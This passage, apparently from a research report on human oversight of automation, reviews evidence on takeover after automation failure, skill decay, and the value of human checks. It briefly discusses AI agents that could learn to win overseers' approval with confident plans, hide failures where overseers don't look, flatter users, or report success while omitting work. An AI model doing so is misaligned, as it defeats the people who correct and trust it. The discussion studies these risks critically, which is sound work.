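A strict rule of obedience can also cause harm. The Boeing's crew followed it perfectly, and the last command they received brought them closer to the Tupolev. Some crews will obey commands that a well-informed person would have refused. The case for obeying anyway is that crews cannot tell in time which commands those are, but this only justifies obedience in emergencies that designers have analysed and tested beforehand. It does not justify a company expecting staff to type in whatever a new AI agent recommends when they have an hour to think about it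 and nobody knows how often the agent is wrong.

### People who carry out instructions from AI

In some laboratory work, AI systems now decide which procedures people carry out. In December 2025, OpenAI reported an experiment in which its GPT-5 model proposed changes to a standard method of copying DNA. Scientists at the company Red Queen Bio carried out each version and entered the results, which the model used to propose the next one. The best method was 79 times as efficient as the original. The scientists contributed no ideas of their own, but the result depended on their skill in carrying out each step properly.

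Less skilled people may gain much less from good instructions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and the rest with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of those without, a difference that chance could easily explain. The beginners could choose when to ask the AI and whether to believe it, so they were not simply carrying out its decisions. But the trial suggests that someone can receive a correct instruction and still fail because they lack hands-on laboratory experience.

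In Anthropic's Project Vend, also from 2025, the human work was closer to paid errands. For about a month, the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its office, choosing the stock and setting the prices. Claude could ask staff of Andon Labs, an AI testing company, to restock the shelves for an hourly fee. The shop lost money, partly because Claude bought metal cubes and sold them at a loss. Anyone shelving the cubes could have compared the two prices, but their job was to restock. There was plenty of time, Claude had no record of running shops well, and no one else's safety depended on prompt obedience, so by the reasoning above, the people doing the work should have been free to object.

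## How well do people take over when automation fails?

A person who backs up a machine may have had nothing to do for hours before it fails. They then have to do the whole job, often when something is already going wrong. They must notice the failure, understand what state the machine has left things in, choose what to do, and do it.

Suppose software controls the heating in a greenhouse, and one winter night it crashes after closing the hot-water valve. The night worker may not notice, because the screen still shows the temperature from before the crash. They may notice the cold but blame the boiler. Even if they find the closed valve, they may open it so far that the heat harms the seedlings. Timing how quickly the worker first touches the controls would reveal little about these mistakes.

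### Situation awareness and the out-of-the-loop problem

Situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The night worker has it if they see that the greenhouse is at 9 degrees, realise that no hot water is flowing, and expect frost damage by morning. Researchers often measure it by pausing a simulation, blanking the displays and asking the operator about them.

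Operators take over more slowly and less well when they have not been doing the task themselves, which is called the out-of-the-loop problem. In slides on the subject, Endsley divides it into trouble detecting that a system has failed and trouble understanding its state.

In the standard experiment, by Endsley and Kiris (1995), participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Each worked at one of the five levels on Endsley and Kiris's scale, from no automation to full automation, with approval and veto in between. The program then failed, and participants had to decide by themselves.

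Participants with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure. Awareness and recovery both tended to be worse at higher levels of automation, and they declined less in people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, because people who only follow a decision take in less about the situation than those who have to make it.

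A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had different results in a control task with a wider range of automation levels. Situation awareness tended to rise with more automation, and recovery after failures had almost no relation to the level.

### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments, including these two, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it automated a later stage of the task or did more within a stage. Few experiments reported how large their effects were, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated the correlation between the rankings, which can range from −1 to 1.

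| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tended to help while it worked and hurt when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations describe how consistent the direction of the results was, so a correlation of −0.34 does not mean that people performed a third worse.

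The trade-off was strongest when the automation went from analysing information to selecting the action. In six experiments that compared systems on either side of that boundary, more automation correlated with better routine performance (+0.68) and worse performance after a failure (−0.90). Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions keeps people aware of the situation, so they recommend leaving operators some part in the choice where takeovers matter.

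The −0.90 is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments appear to have supplied a figure for performance after a failure, and both came from Manzey's own research group. The finding is consistent with the experiments on aircraft icing and military targeting described earlier, but those are among the six, so they do not confirm it independently.

### Does it apply to professionals?

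Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the effect on licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a plant's control room. The crews followed test procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. More automation did not reduce their workload or make them worse at handling failures, and their situation awareness improved.

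Jamieson and Skraaning already doubted that such models apply to complex systems, which they think differ in kind from simple ones. They saw the simulator results as further evidence against applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), replied that the experiment had tested a fault in the plant rather than a failure of the automation. In the simulator, a valve stuck while the computerised procedures kept working. This is like testing how much drivers depend on satellite navigation by closing a road and leaving the navigation on. Better support might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that does not show how they would cope without the support.

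Wickens and colleagues also point out that the study didn't measure routine performance. In the awareness test, operators had to identify which plant readings were important, not what the readings were, so they could pass using general knowledge. Eight crews in each condition may also have been too few, because comparing the same eight crews across conditions reliably detects only very large differences, of more than one standard deviation. The operators also rated their out-of-the-loop trouble as greater with more automation, which fits the lumberjack effect.

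The two researchers answered that a null result is still informative, and said they suspect the effect is trivially small outside the laboratory. In 2024, they added that experiments define automation failure too narrowly. Automation often goes wrong because something it relies on has failed, as the altimeter did on Turkish Airlines flight 1951. This is a fair criticism of the laboratory studies, but it doesn't justify the simulator test, because the stuck valve did not make the procedures give bad advice.

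Other nuclear studies also had mixed results. Tao, a nuclear engineer, compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. The more automated procedures improved performance and reduced mental workload but lowered situation awareness. In another project, researchers made a computerised procedure show green ticks beside steps whose conditions the plant had not met. Unlicensed operators at a training centre did not notice the errors. In a follow-up at a power plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as their rules and training required. This suggests working habits may protect professionals, though the extra checking takes effort.

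To settle the dispute, researchers would need to make the support system itself fail in front of licensed crews, for example by recommending a wrong step. They would need to compare support that only analyses information with support that selects actions, and ask crews about actual plant readings just before the failure. Each crew should face only one failure, after a long reliable period, because people often miss the first failure and do better on later ones. The study would also need many more crews, probably from several plants, and researchers would have to agree beforehand what size of effect is too small to matter. Until then, the lumberjack effect is reasonably well supported for students on simple tasks but uncertain for trained crews.

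### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. In its 2012 final report, the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, used the flight recorders to reconstruct how the pilots took over from the automation.

The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet at night while the captain rested. Two copilots were at the controls, and the less experienced one was flying. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings stopped agreeing, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual stall protection. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and to recover, a pilot has to lower the nose.

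| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Aircraft and instruments | Crew |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The aircraft starts to roll right | The pilot flying takes control and raises the nose |
| 0:05 | The stall warning sounds briefly | The other copilot asks what it is |
| 0:11 | The aircraft is climbing | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds, and soon asks the pilot flying several times to descend |
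| 0:31 | The left-hand speed display is correct again | |
| 0:44 | The nose is down to about 6 degrees and the roll is under control | The other copilot is about to call the captain |
| 0:46 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously | The pilot flying sets full thrust and raises the nose |
| About 1:01 | All three speed displays agree | The pilot flying keeps raising the nose |
| 1:37 | The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute; the stall warning stops soon afterwards | The captain returns |
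| About 2:12 | The speed readings return and the stall warning starts again | The pilot flying lowers the nose |
| 4:23 | The recording ends | |

The crew noticed at once that they had to fly the aircraft, because a loud warning sounded when the autopilot disconnected. They never worked out why it had disconnected or that the aircraft had stalled. No message showed that the speed readings disagreed, and neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. They had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the stream of other messages they faced that night.

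Missing information explains only part of what happened. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, and the right-hand one, in front of the pilot flying, for at most 61 seconds. The readings disappeared again later because the stall had made the measured speed so low that the computers rejected it. Below 60 knots, the computers also rejected the measurement that triggers the stall warning, so the warning stopped while the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice, he reacted by raising the nose, which silenced the warning.

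Surprise may explain the first few seconds. The BEA attributes the abrupt first input by the pilot flying to startle and shock, made worse by a lack of practice at high altitude. He was already worried about the weather, and an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning. The BEA finds it much harder to explain why he kept raising the nose. Its possible explanations include that he mistook the shaking of the stall for a sign of flying too fast, and that a guidance display was showing a command to climb.

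The engines and flight controls of flight 447 worked throughout, so the pilot's handling of the aircraft caused the crash. Other crews had also lost their speed readings in cruise and, like this one, had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre, but none had strayed far from their flight path. The crew could probably have survived without understanding the fault if they had kept the aircraft roughly level until the speeds came back, which they had nearly done after 44 seconds.

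The captain had a harder task than either copilot. When he returned, the aircraft was falling and a warning kept starting and stopping. He had not seen how any of it began. The copilots told him they had lost control and tried everything.

### What surprise does to trained pilots

We can't tell from an accident how the same crew would have done if they had expected the problem. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested this by giving 20 airline pilots the same stall twice in a simulator, once when they expected it and once when they didn't. The pilots averaged about 7,000 flying hours and had just practised recovering from stalls.

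The researchers told the pilots when to expect one of the two stalls. Before the other, they said that a new part of the experiment, on illusions of motion, had begun. They then asked the pilots to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, so that the pilots were looking away from their instruments when the stall began. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

| Part of the recovery | Pilots who did it correctly when they expected the stall | When they did not |
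|---|---|---|
| Switching off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Starting by lowering the nose, without strong turning inputs | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowering the nose promptly and for long enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Using the trim control to help keep it down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer steps correctly when surprised, and none followed more. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, though some of the increase was probably time spent looking back at the instruments. The distraction is a weaker explanation for the mistakes they made once they had responded. Landman and colleagues argue that surprised pilots have to give up their existing idea of what is happening, which takes mental effort, before they can recall the right procedure. One pilot said he had a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

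All 20 pilots recovered, and on average they lost only about 190 feet more when surprised, so surprise made the recovery less tidy but not dangerous. Their anxiety ratings were not reliably higher either, perhaps because a simulator poses no real danger. A real emergency would probably add fear, and few airline pilots would have practised stalls an hour before it.

### Taking over a car

Car drivers have far less training than pilots. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must keep watching the road. With conditional automation (Level 3), drivers may do something else but must take over when the car signals them to.

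By 2019, researchers had measured takeover times in at least 129 studies, and the results varied widely. Drivers in urgent simulated situations often respond within two or three seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton put 26 drivers under no time pressure, and the drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control. An average is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because the slowest drivers need much more time.

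How quickly drivers take over also depends on what they were doing beforehand. Shi and Bengler's meta-analysis, *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities' Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, found that takeovers took longer if drivers had to free their hands first or if the activity kept them from seeing the road. A driver holding a tablet will usually be slower than one listening to the radio.

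A driver can take over quickly but badly. Suppose roadworks block an automated car's lane and the car signals its driver to take over. One driver looks up from a phone, grabs the wheel after a second and a half and swerves into a van. Another takes five seconds to check the mirror, slow down and change lanes. Most studies would record the first driver as faster. Giving drivers more time generally makes them take over later but better, so a longer takeover time can be a good sign.

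For this reason, *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* criticises studies that stop at the first touch of the brake or wheel, and looks instead at how long drivers take to regain steady control. The pilot on flight 447 would have scored well on first response, because he took the controls almost immediately. Regaining steady control can take far longer. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed up to about 40 seconds. A good takeover also requires awareness, and a 2025 review, *Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles*, examines how researchers measure it.

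Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, because researchers cannot create such dangerous situations on real roads (Soares, Lobo and colleagues, 2021, *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation*). Participants usually know that a takeover is coming and often face several in a session. A driver who gets their first takeover request after months of smooth motorway trips may do considerably worse.

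### Taking over from an AI agent

When an AI agent fails partway through a job, the operator often has more time to take over than a pilot or driver does, because files stay as they are until somebody changes them. However, the operator may have much more to understand.

Suppose an agent spends six hours overnight moving a shop's orders to a new database and stops about two-thirds of the way through. The developer who takes over in the morning has to find out which orders the agent moved, whether it changed how prices are stored, and whether any of its temporary programs are still running. The shop is still open, and each new order makes the situation harder to sort out. Restoring last night's copy would lose the orders customers have placed since. Continuing the move would mean relying on hundreds of small choices that the agent made and the developer may not have noticed.

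The failure in this example was also easy to notice only because the agent stopped. If it had reported success but left out the refunds, people might not have checked until a customer complained.

Like the captain of flight 447, the developer arrives late to a situation that others have created. The developer may have a log of every command, which the captain did not have. But a log of six hours' work can take a long time to read, and it may not include the agent's reasons.

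Ma, Koedinger and colleagues watched professionals build models with a coding agent. The professionals often could not explain a model they had just built, even though they had been present throughout. Someone taking over work that an agent had done overnight would presumably know even less at first. But nobody in the study had to repair the agent's work or finish it without the agent.

A direct test would stop an agent partway through a job and ask developers to finish it. A comparison group would finish a job that a colleague had left half done, since taking over unfamiliar code is difficult whoever wrote it. Researchers should measure how long each developer takes to get a correct, working system and how many faults remain. The time until a developer types the first command would be as uninformative as the time a driver takes to grab the wheel.

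Finishing a large job by hand may not be realistic. If the agent did in six hours what would take a person three weeks, the developer will probably have to restore an earlier state and run an agent again. This requires less understanding of what went wrong, but it requires a recent copy of the data that the agent could not alter, and the backups at PocketOS were not protected in this way.

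## Do people lose the skills that checking and taking over require?

People who check a machine's work or take over from it need to know how to do that work. Most of them learned by doing it, and automation leaves them less of it to do. Bainbridge expected their skills to fade as a result.

Suppose a translator who reviews machine translations of contracts approves one in which "may terminate" has become "must terminate". The translator may have skimmed the sentence (inattention), known the foreign legal term once but forgotten it after years of only reviewing (skill decay), or reviewed machine translations for their whole career and never learned it (failure to learn). The mistake is the same in each case, but the remedy differs, because rest can help a tired translator pay attention but can't teach them a legal term.

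An employer could ask the translator to translate the sentence by hand, without hurry. A correct translation would suggest inattention, but a wrong one could mean that the translator had lost the skill or never learned it. Telling those two apart would require a record of how well the translator did years earlier, which researchers seldom have.

### What airline pilots remember

Researchers usually study forgetting by training people, keeping them away from the task and testing them again. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer did this with instrument flying in 1971. After four months without flying, their pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but their mental skills, such as recalling procedures and picturing the aircraft's position, had declined significantly.

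Airline pilots, by contrast, fly regularly but mostly watch the automation do it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, with and without their usual automation. The pilots had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours.

The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. With the autopilot off, and without the display that shows them how to move the controls, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses during the arrival. They missed somewhat more speeds and altitudes than with full automation, but chance could explain the difference. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying this way.

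The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer. Only one finished without a significant error. Seven were at least two nautical miles off at the point where a crew must abandon a landing if it cannot see the runway, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Nearly all the pilots could still tune and follow the beacons, but they had trouble consulting the chart, keeping track of where they were and working out what came next.

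The researchers also secretly broke some instruments and disabled the warnings. When one altimeter began to lag, every pilot said that something was wrong, but five did not look at the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, as on flight 447, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times.

This is consistent with decay, but nobody had tested these pilots when they were younger. The evidence that they were once good at navigating by beacon is that they reported considerable training in it. Navigation may also simply be harder than holding a course. The 1971 experiment makes decay more likely, because it included a test before the break and found the same pattern.

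Casner and colleagues suspected that the pilots who lost the most skill were those who had stopped following along while the computer navigated. Pilots who reported more stray thoughts during the session did make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). But with only 16 pilots the correlation is imprecise, and stray thoughts could have caused errors that day even in pilots who had lost no skill.

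Hand-flying skills can also fade without practice. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent practice predicted how well they flew a manual approach better than total flying experience did.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera in the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced such a system in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked with and without it.

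*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 endoscopists averaged almost 28 years' experience.

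A comparison like this can show that detection fell and that chance is an unlikely explanation, but not that the AI caused the fall, because other changes between the two periods could have caused it. One important change came on 1 January 2022, when Poland suspended its screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the extra workload might explain the result.

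Budzyń and colleagues still found the decline after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. But they had no record of why more than a third of the patients were referred, or of how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not rule out differences between the patients or more hurried examinations as the cause.

The examinations done with AI also suggest another cause. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, a smaller share than they had found alone before they had AI. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, either the doctors had become so much worse that the AI could not make up for it, or the patients or working conditions had changed.

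Even if the AI was responsible, skill decay is a doubtful explanation. The doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI, and the number they did without it fell by only 18%. With that much practice, it would be surprising if they forgot in three months how to do what they had done for decades. Budzyń and colleagues call the effect deskilling in their title, but they suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, which is inattention rather than a loss of skill.

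In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may get less practice at spotting them and concentrate on other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, the Polish researchers said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses, not to give definitive conclusions.

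### Later studies of colonoscopy

A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect over a longer period. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

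| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 experienced (Budzyń) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| 6 experienced (Pedersen) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced (Pedersen) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing access to the AI. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had it. Afterwards, they found about as many as they had at the start, once the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination.

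The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a fall of about a fifth in the odds of finding an adenoma would fit both. Budzyń and colleagues estimated a fall of 31%, with a range of 11% to 47%. For the experienced Norwegians, the range runs from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The experienced Norwegians may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it made no clear difference to what they found while they were using it. The Norwegian count also left out the smallest growths, where a loss might be easiest to see.

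Okumura, Kudo and colleagues followed one Japanese hospital for three years and report in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) that detection without AI did not decline, and that the doctors who were best at finding adenomas improved. In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), Henry and East noted that the hospital's doctors had found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and asked whether AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. Okumura's team attributed the difference to chance or to unmeasured differences between patients in *Reply to Henry and East* (2026). They added that their doctors switched between working with and without AI throughout, which makes the effects hard to separate.

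The case that AI quickly harms experienced endoscopists' skills is therefore weaker than it looked in 2025. The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI only in the Polish study.

Introducing a tool to different teams in random order, as Gan and Gan propose, would give better evidence. Teams that did not yet have the tool would show what else had changed in the same months. Researchers could also randomly choose some teams to get extra practice. If those teams kept their skills and the others did not, lost practice would be the likely cause of the decline.

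### People who never learn

A study of experienced doctors cannot show whether novices fail to learn a skill. All of Pedersen and colleagues' participants had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, and the Japanese researchers excluded examinations by novices. Casner and colleagues likewise warn that their finding about hand-flying assumes that pilots mastered it in the first place.

In another letter about the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the AI's marks may never learn to search the bowel wall systematically. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled less when AI was on. However, *Reply to Henry and East* cites a 2025 study by Orzeszko and colleagues in which, according to its title, using AI in initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies. Programming experiments have mixed results too.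 According to Gan and Gan, Shen and Tamkin found in 2026 that AI help can affect how well people learn a new programming library, and that the effect depends on how they use the help.

An organisation could take a long time to notice that its newer staff have not learned to catch subtle errors, because experienced staff can still catch them. When the experienced staff retire, the organisation may find that their successors never learned to do this, even though nobody's performance has declined.

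### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

The broadest claim about lost skills comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that people must oversee AI agents while the agents run, because nobody can test every possible sequence of actions beforehand and reviewing only the final output misses errors. Reliable oversight takes attention, judgement and knowledge of the task, and they argue that long use of AI erodes all three. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies now build and deploy agents makes this worse.

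There is good evidence that oversight takes attention and, for subtle errors, skill. The experienced radiologists described earlier rejected more of the AI's wrong suggestions than the beginners did, though fewer than half. But some checks need little skill. The students in Skitka's simulated cockpit only had to glance at a gauge, and those with an aid often didn't look.

Some evidence also supports the claim that using agents erodes attention. In Anthropic's experiment, testers who had answered 50 or more prompts refused fewer dangerous commands than testers early in a session. Tiredness or habit could explain this, and a break might reverse it.

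Lasting loss of skill is much less certain. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of losing touch with their code, and a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. Weaker connectivity suggests that people were doing less mental work during the task, but it does not show that they had become less able to do it. To show lasting loss, researchers would have to spend months following people who oversee agents and test them without the agents.

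The conclusion also treats using an agent and overseeing it as the same activity. People lose practice because the agent does the task, but careful oversight can restore some of that practice. An accountant who recalculates a few of an agent's figures by hand every day is still practising accountancy, unlike one who just clicks "approve". A more accurate conclusion would be that passive oversight weakens the overseer's skills. Mitchell and colleagues would probably accept this, since most of their paper is about ways to make oversight more active.

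### Careless approvals as training signals

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired overseers could make the agents themselves worse. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback and judge agents partly by how users respond. Suppose an agent can present the same plan in two ways. One version lists three risks, and users take four minutes to read it and often refuse. The other is two confident sentences, which users approve in five seconds. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour the confident version. Users will then have less to examine, approve even more readily, and give even less useful feedback.

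This can happen without the developer intending it, simply because approval is easier to measure than whether an action was right. Mitchell and colleagues raise a more worrying possibility, that an agent able to predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect could confine its failures to those areas.

Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a potential problem, and nobody has yet observed the whole loop. Parts of it are plausible, and they cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But the loop also requires that developers train on approvals and have no stronger signal to correct those approvals. A coding agent whose confident plans lead to failed tests or reversed changes would score worse if the developer also counted those outcomes. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other models. They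 see this as a further loss of human correction, but it would also weaken this loop.

### Three objections

One of three objections the paper answers is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent carries out a plan the user has to keep track of, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The comparison with search engines is weak, but the Norwegian and Japanese results show that a decline in skills is not inevitable. People may also adapt in the wrong direction, by learning to approve faster.

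Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. The reply is that they would help only partly, because reading an explanation takes the same attention and judgement that people are losing, and explanations can create unwarranted trust. A better interface also can't supply missing expertise or make a long session less tiring. This reply is convincing up to a point, since people in several of the experiments described earlier missed errors with the correct information in front of them.

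The last objection is that better-aligned agents, which more reliably do what people want, will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that alignment will remove the need for oversight, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on human preferences relies on the same weakened judgement. But the objection has some force even if agents are imperfect, because fewer errors get through in total if an agent's errors become rarer faster than its overseers' skills decline. Whether that is good enough depends on what happens when people have to work without the agent.

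### Measuring and maintaining the ability to check

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research propose a way to answer this question with numbers. They say an organisation whose staff check work using an automated checker that sometimes fails should decide what share of a specified kind of error staff must catch without it, test whether they can, and give them enough practice to meet that target.

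The test mixes planted errors with correct cases, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error. Gan and Gan score it with a standard measure of sensitivity:

*d′* = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of correct cases rejected)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A team that catches 50% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct cases scores 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645. To catch 90% with the same false alarm rate, it would need a score of 2.926. In their model, the amount of evidence people can draw on is the square of this score, so going from 50% to 90% takes about three times as much evidence (8.56 compared with 2.71).

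Repeating the test shows how fast the ability declines, and training records show how long it takes to rebuild. Suppose a team loses 10% of its ability each month and new training takes four months to have any effect. To stay above the minimum until then, the team's starting ability must be about 1.37 times the minimum (1/0.9³). Training that starts only once the checker fails would come too late for the first few months.

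They also simulate an organisation that weighs the cost of practice and training against the harm from missed errors. The better its checker, the less it gains from human skill on an ordinary day, and the less practice it pays for. These are the results of the simulation, not measurements:

| Quality of the checker | Errors caught while it works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
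|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Highest | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

This can happen even when the organisation is not complacent. In the simulation, it foresees the loss of skill and accepts it. The best checker is still worth having, because an organisation that uses it misses 8.8% of errors over a long period that includes failures, compared with 15.0% with the worst checker.

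If the organisation kept its people skilled enough to catch at least half the errors whenever the checker fails, its costs would not rise with either of the two weaker checkers, because it already keeps people that skilled. With the best checker, costs would rise by about 15%, but the total would still be about a third lower than with the middle checker. An organisation that bears only part of the harm from its errors has less reason to pay to maintain this skill, which is one argument for a fixed minimum.

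Testing would cost extra. With 100 planted errors and 100 correct cases, an organisation could distinguish a team that catches half the errors from one that catches 90%, but it could not detect the decline in skill from one test to the next. For that it would need many more cases, longer intervals between tests, or results from many people.

Some industries already require practice. In the United States, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to keep an active licence, and must pass an operating test every year. An airline pilot must have made three takeoffs and landings in the previous 90 days. Gan and Gan propose basing these minimums on the share of errors people must be able to catch, rather than on hours or landings.

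The 15% depends on assumed costs and rates, so a real organisation would have to measure its own. Planted errors test only for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant. People who know they are taking a test will also probably concentrate, so the test measures what they can do when they try. A reviewer could pass it every quarter and still approve a bad command during ordinary work.

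## When does a human step add to automation's benefit, and when does it subtract?

A person who checks a machine's work will correct some of its mistakes but also overrule it in some cases where it was right. The check improves accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes. That depends on the machine as well as the person, so a useful check can become harmful when the machine improves.

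### The value of a check

Suppose a company uses software to choose the spare part for each customer's broken appliance, and a clerk can replace the choice before the part ships. A choice is right if the part fits, and more than one part may fit. Five chances determine what the clerk adds:

| Symbol | The chance that | Value in this example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | the software's choice is wrong | 5% or 1% |
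| *c* | the clerk rejects a wrong choice | 40% |
| *f* | the clerk rejects a right choice | 3% |
| *r* | the clerk's replacement is right, if the software was wrong | 80% |
| *s* | the clerk's replacement is right, if the software was right | 50% |

The clerk gains a correct order when the software is wrong, the clerk rejects its choice and the replacement fits. The clerk loses a correct order when the software is right, the clerk rejects its choice anyway and the replacement doesn't fit. In every other case, the outcome is the same as it would have been without the clerk. Therefore:

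gain in accuracy = *p* × *c* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × (1 − *s*)

The value of *c* is within the range of catch rates in the experiments described earlier, and the other values are illustrative. *s* is lower than *r* because a clerk who rejects a good choice has probably misunderstood what the customer needs. For 10,000 orders, the averages are:

| | Software wrong 5% of the time | Software wrong 1% of the time |
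|---|---|---|
| Wrong choices by the software | 500 | 100 |
| Wrong choices the clerk puts right | 160 | 32 |
| Right choices the clerk spoils | 142.5 | 148.5 |
| Change in correct orders | +17.5 | −116.5 |
| Gain in accuracy | +0.00175 | −0.01165 |

The clerk is equally good in both columns, but the better software leaves fewer errors to correct and slightly more right choices to spoil. As a result, the clerk more than doubles the number of wrong parts, from 100 to 216.5. When the software is wrong about 4.5% of the time, the clerk corrects and introduces equal numbers of errors.

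The company may not notice this. The clerk can point to 32 mistakes that would have reached customers, but nobody can recognise the 148 spoiled orders without looking up what the software had chosen.

Even where the check helps, it may not be worth the time. If each order takes two minutes to check, 10,000 orders take 333 hours. With the weaker software, that is 19 hours of checking for each extra correct order.

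The example assumes that the clerk behaves the same way with both versions of the software, but people reject less when errors are rare. If the clerk rejected only 20% of the better software's wrong choices and 0.5% of its right ones, the loss would shrink to about nine orders in 10,000, because a checker who approves nearly everything does little harm or good.

The formula is simpler for a yes-or-no decision, where rejecting one answer means choosing the other. Rejecting a wrong answer always corrects it, so *r* is 1, and rejecting a right answer always introduces an error, so *s* is 0. The same clerk would then improve accuracy only if the machine were wrong more than about 7% of the time.

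### Unequal costs and shared errors

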